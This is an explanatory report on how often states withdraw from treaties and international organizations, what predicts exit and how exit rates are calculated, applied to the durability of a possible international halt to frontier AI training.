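# How often states withdraw from treaties, what predicts exit, and what this implies for a halt to frontier AI training

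## How states leave treaties and how exit is measured

A treaty is a written agreement that binds the states that join it under international law. States join voluntarily, and most treaties also allow them to leave. The rules for leaving are usually in a withdrawal clause near the end of the text, which sets out whether, when and how a party may end its own obligations. Withdrawal is also called denunciation. Scholars have counted withdrawals from treaties on trade, human rights, the environment, weapons and other subjects. These counts are evidence about how likely states would be to stay in an international agreement to halt the training of frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose systems.

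For a long time, few people studied how states leave treaties. Helfer (2005) argued in *Exiting Treaties* that withdrawal clauses vary too much to be boilerplate and that states do use them. He found that most legal scholars thought the clauses were boilerplate, which states rarely negotiate and even more rarely use.

### From notice to exit

Helfer (2012) explains in *Terminating Treaties* that a state that ignores the conditions in a treaty's withdrawal clause is still a party, and may be in breach if it stops performing. Some clauses set an initial waiting period of several years, during which no party may give notice of withdrawal. The Paris Agreement on climate change has a waiting period of three years.

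Once the clause allows it, the government sends a notice of withdrawal to the depositary, the state, organization or official that keeps the treaty's records (often the Secretary-General of the United Nations). The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), the general code for treaties between states, requires the notice to be in writing. If someone other than the head of state, head of government or foreign minister signs it, the other parties may ask for proof of that person's authority. Most notices are two or three stock paragraphs that name the treaty and the date. Few treaties require the government to give reasons, though arms control agreements often do.

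Then the notice period runs, usually for six or twelve months. During this time the departing state is still bound by the treaty and responsible for any breach. Some notice periods also depend on events. A denunciation of the 1949 Geneva Conventions takes effect after a year, but a state that is at war when it gives notice cannot leave until there is peace and the people protected by the conventions have returned home.

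Article 68 of the Vienna Convention also allows a government to revoke its notice of withdrawal at any time before the notice takes effect. South Africa gave notice in October 2016 that it would leave the International Criminal Court (ICC). A South African court set the notice aside (Helfer 2019, *Treaty Exit and Intrabranch Conflict*), and the government revoked it in March 2017. The Gambia also revoked its notice to leave the ICC (Helfer 2019, *Taking Stock of Three Generations of Research on Treaty Exit*).

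When the notice period ends, the state is free of future obligations under the treaty but still bound by those it incurred earlier. After Trinidad and Tobago's denunciation of the American Convention on Human Rights took effect in May 1999, the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights kept its jurisdiction over what the country had done before that date. A departing state also keeps its duties under customary international law, the rules that bind states through general practice. Many investment treaties go further and protect existing investments for another ten to twenty years. Helfer reads these rules together as a deterrent, since a government cannot lawfully do what a treaty forbids as soon as it announces its exit.

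### Treaties without a withdrawal clause

Articles 54 to 56 of the Vienna Convention supply the default rules. Article 54 allows a party to leave in the way the treaty lays down or, at any time, with the consent of all the other parties. Under Article 55 a multilateral treaty stays in force when departures shrink its membership, even below the number of ratifications it needed to start, unless its text provides otherwise. (A two-party treaty ends when either party leaves.)

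Article 56 covers treaties that have no provision on termination, denunciation or withdrawal. A party may not leave such a treaty unless the parties meant to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to it. A state that relies on either exception must give at least twelve months' notice.

The vagueness of "nature" goes back to a disagreement among the drafters, the jurists of the UN's International Law Commission. In 1957 Gerald Fitzmaurice proposed that a treaty without an exit clause should run indefinitely unless all parties agreed to end it, with exceptions such as alliances and commercial treaties. Humphrey Waldock, who took up the subject in 1963, preferred to sort treaties by type. Under his proposal, states could leave trade treaties, alliances, technical cooperation agreements and the founding treaties of international organizations, but not treaties that fixed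 boundaries, made peace or provided for disarmament. The Commission split over his lists and settled on the present wording instead. Helfer reports that scholars still dispute which treaties carry an implied right of exit, and that it is unsettled whether Article 56 binds states outside the Convention. The United Nations lists 119 parties to the Convention.

North Korea tested the rule in 1997, when it tried to denounce the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which has no withdrawal clause. The committee of experts that oversees the Covenant replied that no state could denounce it. The committee reasoned that the omission was deliberate, because the drafters had put exit clauses into comparable treaties of the same period, and that the rights belonged to the country's people, who kept them even if their government changed its mind. The UN Secretary-General reached the same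 result under Article 54, which required the consent of every other party. Denmark, for one, refused. North Korea seems to have given way, since in 2000 it sent the committee an overdue report on its compliance.

### Kinds of clause

Helfer went through the handbooks that the United Nations and other bodies publish for treaty drafters and sorted what he found into six types:

1. A party may leave at any time, as with the International Monetary Fund.
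2. A party may leave only after a fixed number of years, counted from the treaty's entry into force or from the party's own ratification.
3. A party may leave only at fixed intervals.
4. A party may leave on a single occasion, which the treaty defines by a period of time or by an event.
5. A party leaves automatically when it ratifies a later agreement.
6. The treaty is silent, and the default rules apply.

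Arms control treaties have their own type of withdrawal clause, the supreme-interests clause. The standard example is Article XV of the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited US and Soviet defenses against each other's missiles. Article XV let either party withdraw if it decided that "extraordinary events" connected with the treaty's subject had "jeopardized its supreme interests". The withdrawing party had to notify the other and name the events. The United States later withdrew under this article.

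The word "decides" makes this test less demanding than it looks, because the departing state alone judges whether the events are extraordinary, whether they relate to the treaty and whether they endanger the state. The lawyer Abram Chayes pointed this out in the year the treaty was signed. The test restricts withdrawal mainly by making the government put its reasons on record, where allies, rivals and its own legislature can read them.

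### How common the clauses are, and why some notice periods are long

Handbooks show the options open to drafters, but not how often drafters use them. For *Exit, No Exit*, Koremenos and Nau (2010) drew a random sample of 142 agreements from the United Nations Treaty Series, the official collection of registered treaties. They found withdrawal clauses in 60 percent of the sample, according to Helfer's *Flexibility in International Agreements*. Nearly all the human rights agreements had one, while more than half of the security agreements did not. Helfer cautions that most treaties in the sample have only two parties, and he suspects that clauses are more common in multilateral ones. An earlier survey of treaties registered between 1967 and 1971 found withdrawal clauses in about 90 percent.

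Koremenos (2016), in *Escape clauses and withdrawal clauses*, reports that 70 percent of the agreements in the sample for her later book have a withdrawal clause. She also counted escape clauses, which let a party suspend its duties without leaving, and limits on an agreement's duration. Only 13 agreements, about 6 percent, had none of the three.

Koremenos explains the design of treaties, including their notice periods, by the problem the parties face. In an enforcement problem, each party gains by cheating while the others comply. Her opening chapter, *(Re)discovering the continent*, gives the example of environmental agreements in which every state would rather free-ride. In a commitment problem, a government promises something today that it, or its successor, will later be tempted to take back. According to Helfer's account of her results, treaties that address enforcement problems tend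 to have longer notice periods, and those that address commitment problems tend to have longer waiting periods.

If a party can leave a treaty overnight, it can also stop complying overnight, and the others find out too late to protect themselves. A year's notice gives them time to negotiate or prepare. *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement*, a 2020 conference paper, also proposes, as a theory to test, that withdrawal clauses with notice periods attract members, because a state joins more readily when it knows that it can leave and that the others cannot leave suddenly.

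Drafters therefore face a trade-off. Easy exit brings in more states and deeper promises, but it encourages opportunism and makes other states reluctant to invest in compliance. Making exit harder deters opportunists, but it may also sink the negotiation or lead to cheating later. Strict exit clauses also keep doubtful states from joining. Because of this kind of selection effect, a treaty may have few withdrawals more because of which states signed it than because of how its exit clause works.

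### What belongs in the count

A count of withdrawals captures only one way that cooperation ends. In the simplest case, unilateral exit, one state leaves and the rest remain bound. States can also coordinate their exit by leaving together or moving to a replacement treaty. When the United States and the European Communities withdrew from the old General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, they ratified the agreement that created the World Trade Organization, and developing countries had to accept the new terms to keep their market access. These withdrawals moved countries to new trade rules, so counting them as a rejection of such rules would be a mistake.

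Breach differs from exit in that the state breaks the rules, often secretly, while remaining a party. Helfer asks why any government would leave openly when it could cheat with little risk of detection. He answers that a state that has properly left is not subject to the treaty's sanctions or tribunals for what it does afterward, and the remaining parties gain no legal right to break the rules in return. Exit may also harm a state's reputation for keeping promises less than breach does, though leaving a whole organization can harm it more. These advantages do not make breach rare, so where cheating is easy and hard to detect, a low exit rate is weak evidence that states are complying.

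Withdrawal records also miss cases of expiry, since a government that dislikes a fixed-term treaty can wait for it to lapse. A 2005 study by Koremenos found that two-thirds of 146 sampled treaties had a finite duration. The share was nearly 80 percent for economic agreements and 44 percent for human rights agreements. The International Coffee Agreements, for example, ran for five to seven years at a time, and members expected to renegotiate them.

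Threats to withdraw do not appear in the depositary's files either, though they can change how the other parties behave. Helfer cites a press report from May 2017 that President Trump had threatened to leave NATO; no notice of withdrawal followed. Revoked notices, such as South Africa's, fall between threats and completed exits, as does North Korea's attempt to leave a treaty it had no right to leave. Researchers have to decide whether to count notices or completed exits, and two careful datasets can differ for that reason alone.

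### Why the denominator decides the rate

A count of withdrawals means little without a denominator. The example here uses two hypothetical treaties whose parties all joined on the first day, and it leaves out the small amount of time lost when a party left early.

| | Treaty A | Treaty B |
|---|---|---|
| Parties | 50 | 10 |
| Years in force | 20 | 2 |
| Withdrawals | 4 | 1 |
| Withdrawals per treaty | 4 | 1 |
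| Withdrawals per ratification | 8% | 10% |
| Withdrawals per party-year | 0.4% | 5% |

A looks four times as fragile as B when exits are counted per treaty, but the two are about equal when exits are counted per ratification (each act by which a state binds itself). B loses members more than twelve times as fast as A per party-year, meaning one state bound by one treaty for one year. Only the party-year measure accounts for the time states had to leave, which was twenty years for A's parties and two years for B's.

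Party-years are the best unit for a forecast, because a forecast also covers a number of states over a number of years. They take more work to count, since the researcher needs the dates when every party joined and left. They also overstate exposure, because they include years inside a waiting period, when no party could lawfully leave.

### The chance of at least one exit

A small yearly rate can add up. Let h be the probability that a given party withdraws in a given year, N the number of parties and T the number of years. A party stays for one year with probability 1 − h and for all T years with probability (1 − h)^T. If the parties decide independently, all N of them stay throughout with probability (1 − h)^(N × T). The chance that at least one leaves is what remains:

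1 − (1 − h)^(N × T)

Suppose, for illustration, that h is 0.2 percent and a treaty has 20 parties for 10 years, which makes 200 party-years. The chance that nobody leaves is 0.998^200, or about 67 percent, so the chance of at least one exit is about 33 percent. Any single party has about a 2 percent chance of leaving in that decade. With two parties instead of 20, the chance of at least one exit falls to about 4 percent, and with 20 parties it rises to about 55 percent if h doubles.

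It is a strong assumption that states leave independently, because they watch one another and the same shock can hit many of them at once. If all 20 parties either stayed or left together, the chance of any exit in ten years would drop from 33 to 2 percent, but any exit would empty the treaty. Withdrawals also cluster in particular treaties. Helfer reads his data as a sign that a few agreements turned out badly and lost several members each. If one treaty in ten had a yearly exit rate of 2 percent and the other nine had a rate of zero, the average would still be 0.2 percent, but a treaty picked at random would have only about a 10 percent chance of losing any members over ten years.

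It is also unsafe to assume that the exit rate, h, is constant. Elections, new governments and rising costs can raise it in some years and leave it near zero in others. Treaty rules matter too. Under a three-year waiting period and a year's notice, as in the Paris Agreement, no state can leave before the end of the fourth year. Reducing the exposure from ten years to six lowers the 33 percent to about 21 percent, provided that the states that wanted to leave earlier do not all leave as soon as they can.

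The parties also differ in how likely they are to leave and how much their exit would matter. If one of the 20 has a yearly exit rate of 4 percent and the other 19 have a rate of zero, the chance of at least one exit rises only from 33.0 to 33.5 percent, but only that one state can leave. The others can carry on without it if it is a marginal member. But if it is a pivotal party, meaning that its departure alone would defeat the purpose of the agreement, the agreement has a 33.5 percent chance of failing.

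## Counts across all registered multilateral treaties

The UN Charter requires member states to register every treaty they conclude. The registry, the United Nations Treaty Series, lists which states joined and left many of these treaties, and when. Three scholars have used it to count withdrawals across all subjects. Their totals run from 1,430 to more than 4,800, partly because they covered different periods and made different choices about what to count.

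### Three counts

Helfer used records from the treaty offices of the United Nations, the International Labour Organization (ILO), the Council of Europe and similar bodies to count the withdrawals that states notified from 1945 through 2004, for multilateral treaties dating from 1900 onward. He found 1,547 withdrawals and 32,021 ratifications, or 4.8 withdrawals for every 100 ratifications. From 1975 on, a state left a multilateral treaty about once every ten days. But only 191 (3.5 percent) of the 5,416 multilateral treaties concluded after 1945 had lost a member.

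He also calculated a rate for each five-year period by dividing the withdrawals in that period by all ratifications recorded from 1945 to the end of the period. The rate is between 0.5 and 1.3 percent in ten of the twelve periods, including 0.7 percent for 2000–2004. The other two rates, 2.2 and 4.9 percent, appear to belong to the earliest periods and are probably inflated because the denominator omits ratifications before 1945. For example, if a state joined a treaty in 1930 and left it in 1948, the withdrawal counts but the ratification does not. Withdrawals increased in later decades, but so did ratifications, and the rate held steady or fell slightly.

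Schmidt (2023), in *Damaged Relations*, used a script to download the UN's web pages for 7,964 multilateral treaties. He sorted their 144,010 entries into ratifications, withdrawals and a large remainder of other entries, such as signatures, declarations and corrections. He kept only acts by states between 1945 and 2010. He started in 1945 because the UN Charter's duty to register treaties began then, and stopped at 2010 because governments often register them late. This left 74,255 ratifications of 2,579 treaties, and 1,430 withdrawals. He classified 572 of the withdrawals, from 222 treaties, as unilateral exits.

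The largest total comes from Bang-Jensen's *Principled and Pragmatic Exit* (2022). Using the UN's treaty archive, she counted more than 4,800 withdrawals from 1919 to 2019. Withdrawals peaked at times of global transition, such as decolonization and the end of the Cold War, which suggests that exits are not independent of one another.

| | Helfer | Schmidt |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 1945–2004 | 1945–2010 |
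| Ratifications | 32,021 | 74,255 |
| Withdrawals | 1,547 | 1,430 |
| Withdrawals per 100 ratifications | 4.8 | 1.9 |
| Unilateral exits per 100 ratifications | not separated | 0.8 |
| Treaties with at least one withdrawal | 191 of 5,416 (3.5%) | 349 of 2,579 (13.5%) |

### Why the totals differ

The two columns cover almost the same years, but withdrawals per ratification are two and a half times as high in one as in the other. The share of treaties with a withdrawal differs even more, in the opposite direction. The numbers of withdrawals are similar, so the gap comes mainly from the denominators.

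Schmidt counted as a ratification any act that brought a treaty into force for a state, including accessions, acceptances and successions (when a new state takes over an old one's treaties). The count also includes acceptances of amendments, which states often make to treaties they already belong to. Helfer's total is less than half as large. Six extra years of data cannot explain that gap, so he probably counted fewer kinds of act.

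Gaps in the UN registry affect the number of treaties counted, because many treaty pages do not list who joined or left. Schmidt found that this information is missing for only about 2 percent of original treaties open to new members, but for more than 60 percent of amendments and a similar share of closed treaties, which only particular states may join. Schmidt's 2,579 treaties all have at least one recorded ratification. If Helfer's 5,416 treaties include many without a membership record, his 3.5 percent understates how often treaties lose members, because nobody could have observed an exit from those treaties.

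Helfer also excluded withdrawals from treaties that forbid withdrawal or have no withdrawal clause, such as Indonesia's departure from the United Nations in 1965. He left out notices that governments revoked before they took effect as well. His count therefore omits the United States' notice that it would leave the Warsaw Convention, a 1929 treaty on airline liability, which it revoked after using the threat to win the changes it wanted.

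Bang-Jensen's total is higher only partly because it covers a longer period. Before Schmidt narrowed his data to states and to 1945–2010, he had 3,116 withdrawals, including suspensions and terminations, from treaties concluded between 1873 and 2019. Bang-Jensen's archive holds all publicly registered treaties, so some of her 4,800 may be exits from two-party treaties, which states leave far more often than multilateral ones.

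Every count also omits some treaties. Malis and Thrall (2023), in *U.S. Treaties from the UN Treaty Collection*, warn that the UN's data do not contain all US treaties and agreements. Parties that fail to register a treaty lose only the right to invoke it before UN bodies, and governments can avoid the duty to register by calling a deal an arrangement between agencies.

Schmidt checked 222 registered exits against the treaties' withdrawal clauses and found only two that broke the rules. In 2003 the United Kingdom gave four days' notice, instead of three months, before leaving a European agreement on visas for refugees. China left the International Rice Commission without the six months' notice its constitution required. Schmidt suspects that lawful exits are more likely than unlawful ones to reach the registry. If so, the counts understate how often states abandon their commitments, especially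 in the most hostile cases.

### Unilateral and coordinated exit

Schmidt classifies 858 of the 1,430 withdrawals, or 60 percent, as coordinated with other states. He checked all 349 treaties with a withdrawal for signs that the parties had ended the treaty together or left it within a short time of each other. Where one or more states seemed to have left while others stayed bound, he looked for outside evidence, such as news reports or an organization's website, that the treaty was still in force.

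The coordinated cases vary. Some treaties end by common agreement, as the Warsaw Pact did in 1991, and others are replaced by a successor. A state that ratifies the ILO's Convention 138 on the minimum working age automatically leaves nine older conventions, so one act of closer cooperation can be recorded as nine withdrawals. When Greece joined the European Economic Community in 1981, it withdrew from several economic agreements to which the Community already belonged. East Germany left the Warsaw Pact in 1990 because it would soon cease to exist as a state.

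Unilateral exits are the better guide for a forecast about an agreement that one party may want to abandon, and counting only these lowers the rate from 1.9 to 0.8 per 100 ratifications. Many of them are still trivial. Foreign ministries sometimes review their old treaties and denounce the ones that no longer do anything, which Helfer calls "housekeeping". In 2003, for example, Australia's foreign ministry proposed leaving three labor conventions because it saw no purpose in continuing to apply them. Such a withdrawal counts the same in the total as North Korea's departure from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

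Counting unilateral exits separately also makes exits seem less clustered. Helfer inferred that a few agreements each lost several members from his counts of 1,547 withdrawals and 191 treaties, but the first count includes exits from treaties made before 1945 and the second excludes those treaties. In Schmidt's data, treaties with any withdrawals had about four on average, while treaties with unilateral exits had between two and three. Exits therefore do cluster, but some of the mass departures were states moving together to a new arrangement.

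### From totals to yearly rates

Neither scholar reports exits per party-year, but their figures allow rough estimates. Helfer's 0.7 percent for 2000–2004 covers five years, or about 0.14 percent a year. The estimate is rough because his cumulative ratifications include states that had already left. The same division gives 0.1 to 0.26 percent a year across the ten ordinary periods.

Estimating an annual withdrawal rate from Schmidt's data requires guessing how long the average ratification had been in force by 2010. If it was 25 years, the 74,255 ratifications amount to nearly 1.9 million party-years, and the rate is about 0.08 percent a year for all withdrawals and about 0.03 percent for unilateral exits. A guess of 20 or 30 years would change these rates by roughly a fifth.

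The table applies each rate to an imaginary treaty with 20 parties over 10 years, on the assumption that the parties decide independently.

| Basis of the rate | Exits per party-year | Chance that at least one party leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Helfer, all withdrawals, 2000–2004 | 0.14% | 24% |
| Schmidt, all withdrawals | 0.08% | 15% |
| Schmidt, unilateral exits | 0.03% | 6% |

Estimates of how often states withdraw from treaties vary by a factor of four, even though the evidence comes largely from the same registry. Any single base rate depends on what counts as a ratification and whether moving to a replacement treaty counts as leaving. The rates also average over treaties with very different obligations. Many require little of their members, so states have little reason to leave them.

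### Differences between subjects

Schmidt sorted the treaties into four groups by their United Nations subject tags and reported the number of first unilateral exits in each group. A first unilateral exit is the first time any state leaves a given treaty on its own. Dividing each count by the number of treaties in the group gives the share that had lost at least one member this way by 2010.

| Subject | Treaties | First unilateral exits | Share |
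|---|---|---|---|
| Human rights | 396 | 77 | 19% |
| Economic | 1,049 | 121 | 12% |
| Environmental | 454 | 39 | 9% |
| Security | 244 | 9 | 4% |
| All treaties | 2,579 | 222 | 9% |

The four subject groups overlap because a treaty can have tags from more than one list. The Geneva Conventions, for example, count under both security and human rights. The exits in the four rows therefore add up to 246, although there were only 222. The groups also leave out 830 treaties, nearly a third of the total, and none of them had a unilateral exit.

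The human rights and security groups are broader than their labels suggest. The human rights group includes every treaty tagged "labour", a tag nearly as common in the data as "human rights". This helps reconcile the table with Bang-Jensen, who found that states leave economic, labor and environmental treaties more often than security agreements or agreements on physical integrity rights, such as the right not to be tortured. Labor conventions probably account for much of the 19 percent, so it should not be read as the rate at which states abandon bans on torture. The security group includes agreements on narcotics, terrorism, policing and military alliances as well as arms control treaties.

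The shares are not yearly rates, because they depend on how many members each treaty had and for how long, as well as on how willing states were to leave. Suppose every party to every treaty has a 0.05 percent chance of leaving each year. A treaty with 20 parties then has about an 18 percent chance of losing at least one of them in 20 years, while a treaty with 8 parties has about a 4 percent chance over 10 years. These figures are almost the same as the table's shares for human rights and security, respectively, even though every party in the example is equally likely to leave in a given year. Treaty size and age may not explain the low share for security, since that group includes some very large and old treaties, but the table alone is not enough to tell.

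Security treaties rank lowest for exit in both studies, which deserves some weight. But the count includes only nine exits from security treaties, and two or three more would have raised the share by a percentage point. The count leaves out two-party arms control treaties such as the ABM Treaty. It also stops in 2010, before the United States left the Open Skies Treaty, which lets members fly unarmed observation aircraft over one another's territory. States may also be choosier about which security treaties they join, which would lower the share.

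### Older and newer treaties

Exits are concentrated in older treaties. Of the 265 multilateral treaties concluded in the first five years after the Second World War, 37, or 14 percent, had lost at least one member by the end of 2004. Helfer found that the share falls quickly for later treaties. He suggests that states use withdrawal to get rid of outdated agreements, and that treaties may have an average "shelf life", after which members start to leave.

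Time alone would produce some of this pattern, though probably not all of it, because states had almost sixty years to leave a treaty from 1947 and only two or three to leave one from 2002. The 14 percent corresponds to a chance of roughly a quarter of a percent a year that a treaty loses its first member. At that rate, about 6 percent of all the postwar treaties would have lost a member by 2004, if their average age was then about 25 years. The actual figure is 3.5 percent. Gaps in the membership records could account for some of the shortfall. Any remaining shortfall would mean either that the risk rises as a treaty ages or that newer treaties are less likely to lose members than older treaties were at the same age.

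If the risk of withdrawal rises with a treaty's age, the averages in these counts are too high for a new treaty's first years. But this pattern comes from treaties that mostly became outdated slowly, and a treaty on a fast-changing technology might become outdated much sooner.

### Which states leave

Helfer's records were not precise enough to show whether a few states account for most withdrawals. Bang-Jensen was able to answer the question, and found that the states most prone to leave treaties include Canada, Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan, all heavily committed to international cooperation. These states have more chances to leave because they belong to many treaties, but their withdrawals are also high as a fraction of the treaties they have joined. European states and former British settler colonies leave at higher rates than states in other regions, even after allowing for how many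 treaties they belong to.

She distinguishes two motives for exit. In a principled exit, a state leaves because it objects to the norm in the treaty, as when countries with strong women's rights left early labor conventions that barred women from certain work. In a pragmatic exit, a state leaves because it expects the treaty's institutions to act against it for a violation. Many of the exits by Canada or Sweden are probably principled or administrative. A government with a large and careful foreign ministry will formally leave a treaty it no longer means to follow, while another government might just ignore it. A state can therefore have a high rate of such exits and still comply very well with its treaties.

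A halt to frontier AI training would depend far more on the United States than on Sweden. *ExitUS Dataset* (Heinkelmann-Wild) lists more than 160 occasions between 1945 and 2024 on which the United States withdrew its support from an international agreement or organization. An earlier version of the data, used in *After Exit* (Heinkelmann-Wild 2021), had 115 cases through 2020. The dataset's count is not comparable with the others because its definition goes well beyond formal withdrawal. It includes funding cuts, such as President Obama's decision in 2011 to stop paying UNESCO, the UN's educational and cultural agency. It also includes commitments that the United States dropped before they became binding, such as the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1999 and the Kyoto Protocol on climate change in 2001. The United States had signed both but ratified neither, so the registry cannot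 show a withdrawal.

The wider definition does show the trend. Heinkelmann-Wild finds that US withdrawals of support are not confined to recent years, periods of relative decline or presidents who preferred to act alone. According to data he contributed to the Munich Security Conference's *Munich Security Report 2025*, the withdrawals in Donald Trump's first term were less exceptional than many people assume, with similar levels under Bill Clinton. For states in general, the political science site Good Authority reports in *good to know exiting an international organization* that exits from international organizations have not escalated over the past 10 to 15 years.

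Heinkelmann-Wild also examined what happened to institutions after the United States pulled back. Iran stopped complying with the 2015 agreement on its nuclear program, whereas the remaining parties to the Paris Agreement deepened its provisions. His statistical tests support the view that an institution is more likely to survive if other powerful states remain and are willing to lead, or if it has strong resources and legitimacy of its own. He expected survival to be less likely where the United States is essential to solving the problem, for example because of its nuclear weapons or carbon emissions. In such cases the United States is close to being a pivotal party, and whether an agreement can work without it matters more than how often it leaves.

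### What exit costs the state that leaves

Leaving a treaty can make the remaining members less willing to enter other agreements with the state that left. Schmidt estimated this effect from the 222 first unilateral exits, excluding later ones because one exit often prompts others. He used a difference-in-differences design to compare changes in the remaining members' ratifications with changes over the same years among similar states outside the treaty, counting only treaties to which the exiting state already belonged. He matched the two groups on trade, democracy, national power and their earlier record of joining treaties with the exiting state. In the seven years after an exit, the remaining members ratified 7.9 percent fewer such treaties, relative to the outsiders. For an average treaty with 25 members, that means 339 ratifications instead of 368. Outsiders did not change their behavior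 significantly, and the remaining members did not start to hold back before the exit, which is evidence against the explanation that relations had already soured. Unobserved differences between members and outsiders could still bias the result, and the effect was weaker from about 1960 to 1980. It was larger when a major power left, and exits from economic and security treaties also reduced cooperation on other subjects. Schmidt (2024), in *Treaty withdrawal and the development of international law*, adds that exit pushes the remaining members to reform the treaty itself while hindering negotiations elsewhere. The lost cooperation is real, but it seems too small to keep a government in a treaty that it believes endangers its security.

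## International organizations

Some treaties create an organization with a secretariat, a budget and regular meetings. A state that leaves one sheds its obligations but also loses its vote. In *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?*, the political scientists von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2026) report 387 withdrawals between 1914 and 2022, an average of three to four a year. Their data cover 198 countries and 534 organizations.

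The dataset covers organizations with a founding treaty, at least three member states, a secretariat and regular meetings, which excludes informal groups and treaties with no organization attached. No common register records when states join and leave organizations, so the dataset draws on news reports from Factiva, a press database, as well as archives and secondary sources. It contains 488 exits, about 80 percent of them withdrawals. The rest are suspensions, in which the other members force a state out, as the UN World Tourism Organization did with Russia after the invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Suspension can lead to withdrawal. West African organizations suspended Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger after military coups, and the three states then withdrew from the regional bloc, partly to save face.

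A press search probably catches nearly every exit from well-known bodies and misses some from bodies that few journalists follow, so the count is more likely to be too low than too high. A 2019 version of the data had 188 withdrawals for 1945–2014. If that number were complete, the other 39 years in the longer count would account for 199 withdrawals, nearly twice as many per year. This is possible, since those years include the decline of the League of Nations, but the later search may also have found cases that the first one missed.

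### A yearly rate

The 2019 data also allow an estimate of exposure in membership-years. A membership-year is one state belonging to one organization for one year, equivalent to a party-year. *Exit from intergovernmental organizations*, a conference draft by Weyrauch (2021), reports that the 2019 statistical models used between about 150,000 and 420,000 membership-years. The number varies because each model excludes membership-years with missing data on any of its variables.

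Dividing the 188 withdrawals by 420,000 membership-years gives a rate of 0.045 percent a year, or about one exit for every 2,200 membership-years. Daßler and Heinkelmann-Wild (2021), in *International Authority, Democracies, and Exit from International Organizations*, reanalyzed the same withdrawals in a model with 162,127 membership-years. Dividing by that number gives 0.12 percent, which is too high if the model excluded some of the 188 exits because of missing data. The choice of denominator affects the rate more than incomplete counting of withdrawals does. Even if all 387 withdrawals in the longer count had happened within the 420,000 membership-years, the rate would be 0.09 percent.

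If the 20 members of a hypothetical organization decide independently, an annual exit rate of 0.045 percent per member implies a 9 percent chance of at least one exit over 10 years, and a rate of 0.12 percent implies a 21 percent chance. The lower rate falls between the two estimates from Schmidt's treaty data, 0.03 percent for unilateral exits and 0.08 percent for all withdrawals. But the rates for organizations count announcements, because the 2019 data record an exit in the year a government announces it, even if a notice period follows.

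### What the regressions measure

The 2019 study also examined which circumstances make withdrawal more likely. Each observation is one state's membership of one organization in one year, coded 1 if the state decided to leave that year and 0 if it did not. A logistic regression estimates how much each circumstance multiplies the odds of a decision to leave when the others stay the same. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2024) summarize their 2019 findings in *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?* The main drivers were contagion and the distance between a state's preferences and those of the other members. How democratic the state and the organization were also mattered, but nationalism did not.

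Daßler and Heinkelmann-Wild's reanalysis estimates the size and uncertainty of these effects. They kept most of the original variables, added measures of an organization's authority, and used Firth logistic regression, which corrects a bias that arises when the outcome is very rare. The table converts their coefficients and standard errors into odds ratios with 95 percent intervals. An interval that includes 1 is compatible with no effect.

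| Circumstance | Odds of withdrawal multiplied by | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Organization's largest economy left the year before | 21 | 7–63 |
| State votes one point further from other members' average at the UN | 2.9 | 2.1–4.0 |
| Economic rather than security organization | 2.6 | 1.4–4.7 |
| Majority votes produce binding decisions | 2.2 | 1.3–3.6 |
| State scores 10 points higher on a 21-point democracy scale | 1.8 | 1.1–2.9 |
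| Twice as many other members | 0.55 | 0.46–0.65 |
| Government changed between left, right and center | 1.4 | 0.7–2.8 |
| A party in the country stresses national or ethnic identity | 1.4 | 0.7–2.7 |
| State's military capabilities grew by one more unit that year | 0.3 | 0.05–1.6 |

A state one point further from its fellow members has almost three times the odds of leaving, but this raises the yearly risk only from 0.045 percent to about 0.13 percent. The effect of a change of government is inconclusive, since the data are consistent with anything from a modest reduction in the odds of leaving to nearly a tripling.

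The preference measure uses votes in the UN General Assembly to compare a state's general foreign policy with that of the other members, so it may be a poor guide to disputes over whaling quotas or postal rates. The measured effect is therefore probably weaker than the effect of disagreement about the organization's own work. Some unmeasured change, such as a geopolitical crisis, could also drive both the votes and the exits.

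Weyrauch notes that many states are outliers, far from their fellow members, and stay anyway. To find out why, he examined the governments of democracies between 1965 and 2014. Coalitions were no more or less likely than single-party governments to leave an organization. Greater disagreement among a coalition's ministers for foreign and economic policy made withdrawal less likely when the state was an outlier, which fits the idea that ministers who want to stay can block an exit. It made withdrawal more likely in other states, perhaps because one party could push through an exit that few people were watching. The paper is a draft, and the results on disagreement disappear when the measure includes every party in the coalition.

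### Exit as a bargaining move

*Exit from International Organizations* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2025) explains withdrawal as a form of hard bargaining. States compromise when they set up an organization, and later their power and preferences shift. A dissatisfied member first tries to change the organization from inside, using its votes, funding, diplomacy or hold on leadership posts. If that fails, it can threaten to leave, and the other members then have to choose between giving way and carrying on without it. Withdrawal is a last resort, and the state may still hope to come back on better terms.

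This account explains why states leave when their preferences have moved away from those of the other members. They have more to complain about and are less likely to win a vote on reform.

The account also predicts that declining states are more likely to leave. Suppose a renegotiation divides 100 units of benefit in proportion to each side's power at the time, and a state that forces one by threatening to leave loses 5 units. A declining state that could claim 40 units today but only 30 in ten years does better to act now, because it ends up with 35 instead of 30. A rising state that could claim 30 units today and 40 in ten years does better to stay and wait, because acting now would leave it with only 25.

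The example works only if the new terms last. The declining state would gain little by acting early if the other members could reopen the deal once it had weakened further. An organization's rules are usually hard to change, which is one reason states become dissatisfied, but it also makes a concession worth fighting for.

The evidence that decline predicts withdrawal is weaker than the evidence that preferences do. In the 2026 brief, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas report that states losing power relative to others are more likely to withdraw. In Daßler and Heinkelmann-Wild's reanalysis, growing military capabilities are associated with lower odds of leaving, which is consistent with that finding, but the interval runs from a 95 percent reduction to an increase of more than 50 percent. The reanalysis compares a state's capabilities with the year before, which may be a poor test of the theory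 because a government worried about its future bargaining position would look at the trend over decades.

Leaving an organization also has negative consequences for a state, as Schmidt found for treaties. Bakaki and Böhmelt are cited as finding that states that left economic organizations were less likely to conclude bilateral trade agreements in the following year.

### Nationalism

The political scientist Choi disputed the finding that nationalism does not drive withdrawals, arguing that nationalist leaders play a critical role. One of his examples is President Trump's 2020 announcement that the United States would leave the World Health Organization (WHO). The original study measured nationalism from party platforms, and Choi objected that a leader can be more nationalist than his party. He also saw no reason to count opposition parties' nationalism, and he claimed that the measure covered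 only the political right and that the models left out economic conditions.

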